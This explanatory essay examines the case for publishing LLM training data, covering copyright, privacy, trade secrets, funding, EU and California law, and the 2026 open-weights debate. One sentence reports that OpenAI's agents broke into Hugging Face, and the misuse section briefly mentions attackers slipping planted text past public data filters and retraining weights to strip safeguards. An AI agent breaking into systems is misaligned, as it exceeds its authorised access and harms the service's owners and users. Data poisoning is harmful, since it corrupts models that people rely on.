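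The usual example is Books3, the text of about 197,000 books that the programmer Shawn Presser took from a pirate site in 2020. EleutherAI included it in the Pile. In early 2023 Meta named Books3 as a source in its paper on the first LLaMA model. Authors who sued Meta that July quoted the passage in their complaint. Meta released Llama 2 the same month and described its training data only as a mix of publicly available online text.

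In August 2023 the site that hosted Books3 took it down after a complaint from Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. Some versions of the Pile shared since then leave out Books3 and other copyrighted parts. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the original Pile, so an auditor who doesn't find a text in one of these versions can't conclude that Pythia wasn't trained on it.

American copyright law normally sets minimum damages of $750 for each registered work infringed, which would come to almost $150 million for 197,000 books. Keeping data private doesn't remove this risk. Anthropic never published its corpus but still agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, as Wan and colleagues note. Fear of lawsuits explains why developers don't publish their data, but it is a weak reason for the public to accept the secrecy, because authors can hardly enforce their rights in a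 corpus they can't inspect.

Developers can avoid the problem by using only text that anyone may copy. In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners published the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of text that is either in the public domain or under a licence that allows any use. The two 7-billion-parameter models they trained on it did about as well as Llama 1 and 2 models trained with a similar amount of computing, but much worse than newer models trained on far more text.

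The licences can be wrong, because people sometimes upload other people's work and label it as free to use. The Common Pile also leaves out most recent books, news and ordinary web pages, so a model trained on it is a less useful stand-in for a commercial model than Olmo is.

The Apertus team kept ordinary web pages but respected opt-outs. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists the crawlers they don't want. The team took the sites' files from January 2025 and applied them to pages collected in earlier years, when many of these sites had not yet objected. This removed only about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of those in other languages. However, only a website's owner can opt out this way, so a novelist can't do it for a book that someone else has posted.

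### Personal data

Privacy is probably the hardest objection to answer, because the people who could be harmed have no say in the release. Someone can ask a website to delete a page about them, and a company that has kept its corpus private can delete the page there too. But once the corpus is public, nobody can recall the copies other people have made, as LAION found when it tried to withdraw its image links.

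Developers who publish can reply that much of this text is already available from Common Crawl. They can also argue, as LAION did after Thiel's audit, that outsiders can find problems only if the data is public. These replies are weaker for hospital records and chatbot conversations, which were never public, than for ordinary web pages. A developer that trains on such private data has a good reason not to publish it.

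For such data, a developer could let selected researchers search the corpus on its own machines. Lawyers for The New York Times searched OpenAI's training data this way in 2024 for their copyright case against the company. They told the court that after they had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of their work. OpenAI disputed their account, but either way the lawyers depended on equipment that OpenAI controlled.

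Supervised access also prevents anyone outside the chosen group from following up an odd result or noticing something the group wasn't looking for. Some of the proofs described earlier would let a developer answer particular questions without showing anyone the data, but they have the same limitation.

### Trade secrets and competitors

Elon Musk's company xAI has made perhaps the most forceful public case for secrecy. It sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires developers to describe their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training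 data?*

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secret (CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*). This is a fair point about individual documents, but a company can own a secret in how it selects and combines them. Anyone can download Common Crawl, so the valuable part is knowing which pages to drop and which to repeat seven times. A developer that publishes its exact training mix reveals this, even though an auditor looking for a medical record doesn't need to know it.

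Published training data could save a developer's rivals a lot of money. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that in some cases 82 percent of a training effort goes into exploratory work instead of the final model. Ai2 sees this as a reason to publish, since other groups then don't have to repeat the same experiments, but a company whose investors paid for those experiments will see it as a reason to keep the data private. The company could limit the loss by publishing the data behind a model it has already replaced, which would still be useful to auditors.

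### Misuse

The risk of misuse is a serious argument against releasing very capable models, but it applies more to their weights than to their training data. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to drop its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. Someone who wants dangerous instructions will usually find them faster with a search engine than in six trillion tokens of training data taken from the same web.

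Publishing the data adds some risks. Attackers can practise getting planted text past a public filter, and a group with enough money could train its own model without any safeguards. A developer that has filtered out hazardous documents could also do harm by publishing them as a separate collection, but it could withhold them and publish the rest. In principle, a developer worried about misuse could publish its training data without releasing the weights. Auditors could then search the corpus for test questions or private records, although they would have to trust the developer's claim that it used that corpus.

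### Who pays for fully open models

Even a developer with none of these objections needs someone to pay for the training. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 in 2014, and his estate still funds it. In August 2025 the institute won a further $152 million for five years of work on open models for science, with $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia (Ai2, 2025).

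The grant provides about $30 million a year. The final training of Olmo 3 cost about $2.75 million in computing. If exploratory work took 82 percent of the effort, the total was around $15 million, so the grant could pay for roughly two such efforts a year, not counting salaries and assuming models don't get larger. Anthropic's copyright settlement was ten times as large as the entire grant.

In March 2026 Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left to work on AI at a larger scale. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether keeping pace with the tech giants was the best use of donations. GeekWire reported that by May at least ten former Ai2 staff, including Farhadi, had joined Microsoft's superintelligence team. They were a small share of Ai2's staff of about 200, but they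 included the core of the Olmo team. Luca Soldaini and Kyle Lo, who had helped build Dolma, were among those who joined Microsoft.

People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that changes in funding had contributed to the departures. Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions. It used to give the institute an overall annual budget but now funds specific proposals.

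Ai2 has continued to publish. Its new computing cluster began operating in May, and Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, returned to lead the group. On 30 November Ai2 began a series of four fully open releases over one week. The first two, Olmicro and DR Tulu 2, have at most 4 billion parameters, an eighth as many as the largest Olmo 3. Their small size may reflect the limits Hilf described, but Ai2 also says researchers had asked for small models they could study on modest hardware.

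Other groups that train fully open models have different backers. Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus. Stanford's Marin project uses computing time from Google, and a university in Abu Dhabi backs LLM360, the project behind K2-V2. Hugging Face and Gensyn are companies with investors, while EleutherAI is a non-profit. Several sponsors have commercial reasons to help. Nvidia sells more chips if many organisations train models, and Hugging Face runs the site where people share them. These motives don't make the releases less useful to an auditor, but a sponsor could withdraw its support if its interests changed.

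### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission provides a form on which developers list the main public datasets they used and state whether they licensed data, whether they used data from their users or from other models, and how they dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

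The form requires little detail. Developers can report the amount of text in one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Open-1B's 400 billion tokens and Olmo 3's six trillion both fall within it. For web pages it crawled itself, a developer lists the top 10 percent of websites by amount of text taken. Smaller companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 sites, whichever is fewer. A small website would probably not appear on the list even if the developer had copied every page.

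The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). It can also demand information that developers don't have to publish.

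Under the Act, a developer that publishes a model's weights, along with information about its design and use, under a free licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and business customers. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest Olmo 3 took about a tenth of that. Since the exemption doesn't depend on publishing the training data, it gives an open-weight developer no reason to become fully open.

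California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems available to Californians and released or substantially changed since the start of 2022, whatever the size of the developer. Popular AI lists the twelve topics developers must cover, which include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected them, and whether it used synthetic data. The law sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

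OpenAI's summary under this law groups the data for its various systems into broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says it began collecting around 2018. The table compares what an auditor can learn from this summary with what they could learn from a public corpus.

| An auditor's question | OpenAI's summary | Ai2's public datasets for Olmo 3 |
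|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use text written by AI models? | Yes | Yes, and anyone can read the examples |
| Did it use data from its own users? | Yes | Anyone can check the sources listed for each dataset |
| Which data went into which model? | The broad groups don't show this | Separate datasets for each training stage |
| Does the data contain a given book, test question or private record? | No way to tell | Search for it |

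Even a vague summary has some use. An illustrator who suspects that a company copied their work may learn from it which source and years to investigate. And if a developer had publicly denied using personal data, finding someone's address in its model's output would be good evidence against that denial.

The courts are still deciding whether California can require even this much. xAI argues that the law forces it to speak, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, replies that the summaries are ordinary commercial information that helps consumers choose between products (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The state's lawyers also argue that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

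In March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

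The state's reply to the trade-secret claim creates a problem for auditors. Allowing summaries to be more general makes them easier to defend in court, but it also reduces what anyone can check with them.

### What counts as open source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the definition of open-source software that most programmers accept, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe all the data and say where others can get the parts that are public or for sale, but doesn't have to share data that it can't legally pass on. The OSI had in mind cases such as medical records, which hospitals can't publish. Under a stricter rule, nobody could call a model trained on them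 open source.

This makes sense if the aim is to let others build a similar model. It works less well for an audit, because an auditor can't tell from a description of a million private records whether one of them is false or planted. The Free Software Foundation is stricter, and said in 2024 that it couldn't call a machine-learning application free unless its training data and the related scripts respected users' freedom.

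Few developers meet even the OSI's definition. In July 2026, OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, counted five models validated as meeting it. Only 25 organisations had endorsed the definition, and hardly any of them were developers. In June 2026, G7 ministers described the meaning of "open source AI" as still disputed.

Other groups grade each part of a release. The European Open Source AI Index marks 14 components of a model as open, partly open or closed. Of the 123 models it covered in July 2026, YuLan-Mini, BLOOM, Olmo 3 and Apertus ranked highest, while Llama, Mistral and Qwen ranked much lower. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework has three classes, and developers are expected to release training data only for the highest, Open Science.

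### The dispute over open weights in 2026

In July 2026 openness in AI became a political issue in Washington. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as good as the best American ones, and there were rumours that the US government would restrict Chinese open models. OpenAI's agents had also just broken into Hugging Face.

On 24 July, a group of companies published Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which opposes "premature restrictions" on open models. More than 200 organisations have now signed it, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but not Anthropic. The signatories argue that open weights lower prices, prevent dependence on a single supplier and let many people look for weaknesses. They concede that nobody can recall released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but answer that defenders need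 models as capable as the attackers'.

The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, whose code anyone can study, but they don't ask developers to publish their training data. Their closest request is for policymakers to invest in shared datasets. Several signatories are among the companies that disclosed the least about their own data to Wan and colleagues.

Ai2 answered the same day with *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), which argues for going further and cites studies that outsiders could do only because Ai2 had published more than weights. For example, Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make a model's progress look larger than it is. Nobody could have looked for such copies without the corpus. Ai2 depends on funding for this kind of work, so it has an interest in the argument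 too, but the example is a good one.

James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, agreed with the impulse behind the letter but called open weights "open distribution" rather than openness. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), Landay argues that outsiders need the data to learn how it shapes a model's cultural assumptions or how fairly the model represents different groups. He wants universities to build models with open data because they can work on longer timelines than companies. The institute's standard is the Open Science class of the Model Openness Framework. But as the article describes it, a developer could meet that standard by publishing a thorough, auditable account of its data instead of the data. Depending on what "auditable" means, this could leave the same gap as the OSI's definition.

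In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell, questions the motives of nearly everyone in the debate over open models. He writes that open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, that Nvidia gains when many customers train their own, and that academics like him need open models for their research. He also discloses that he works for Google DeepMind. He takes the security worries seriously because safeguards on closed models, though imperfect, make misuse harder, and because the victim of an attack using a closed model at least knows which company to hold responsible.

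Artzi's main doubt is about money. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but they can't donate the chips and electricity that training needs. If open-weight developers also train on the answers of closed models, as some American companies allege, then the closed companies are covering part of their costs. Fully open models depend on closed ones in a similar way, since Ai2 used answers from OpenAI's models in its training data.

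Artzi suspects Chinese industrial policy may decide the matter, whatever Americans conclude. If so, auditors will have plenty of capable weights to test but not much more data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers of open-weight models, scores of only 32 and 26 out of 100.
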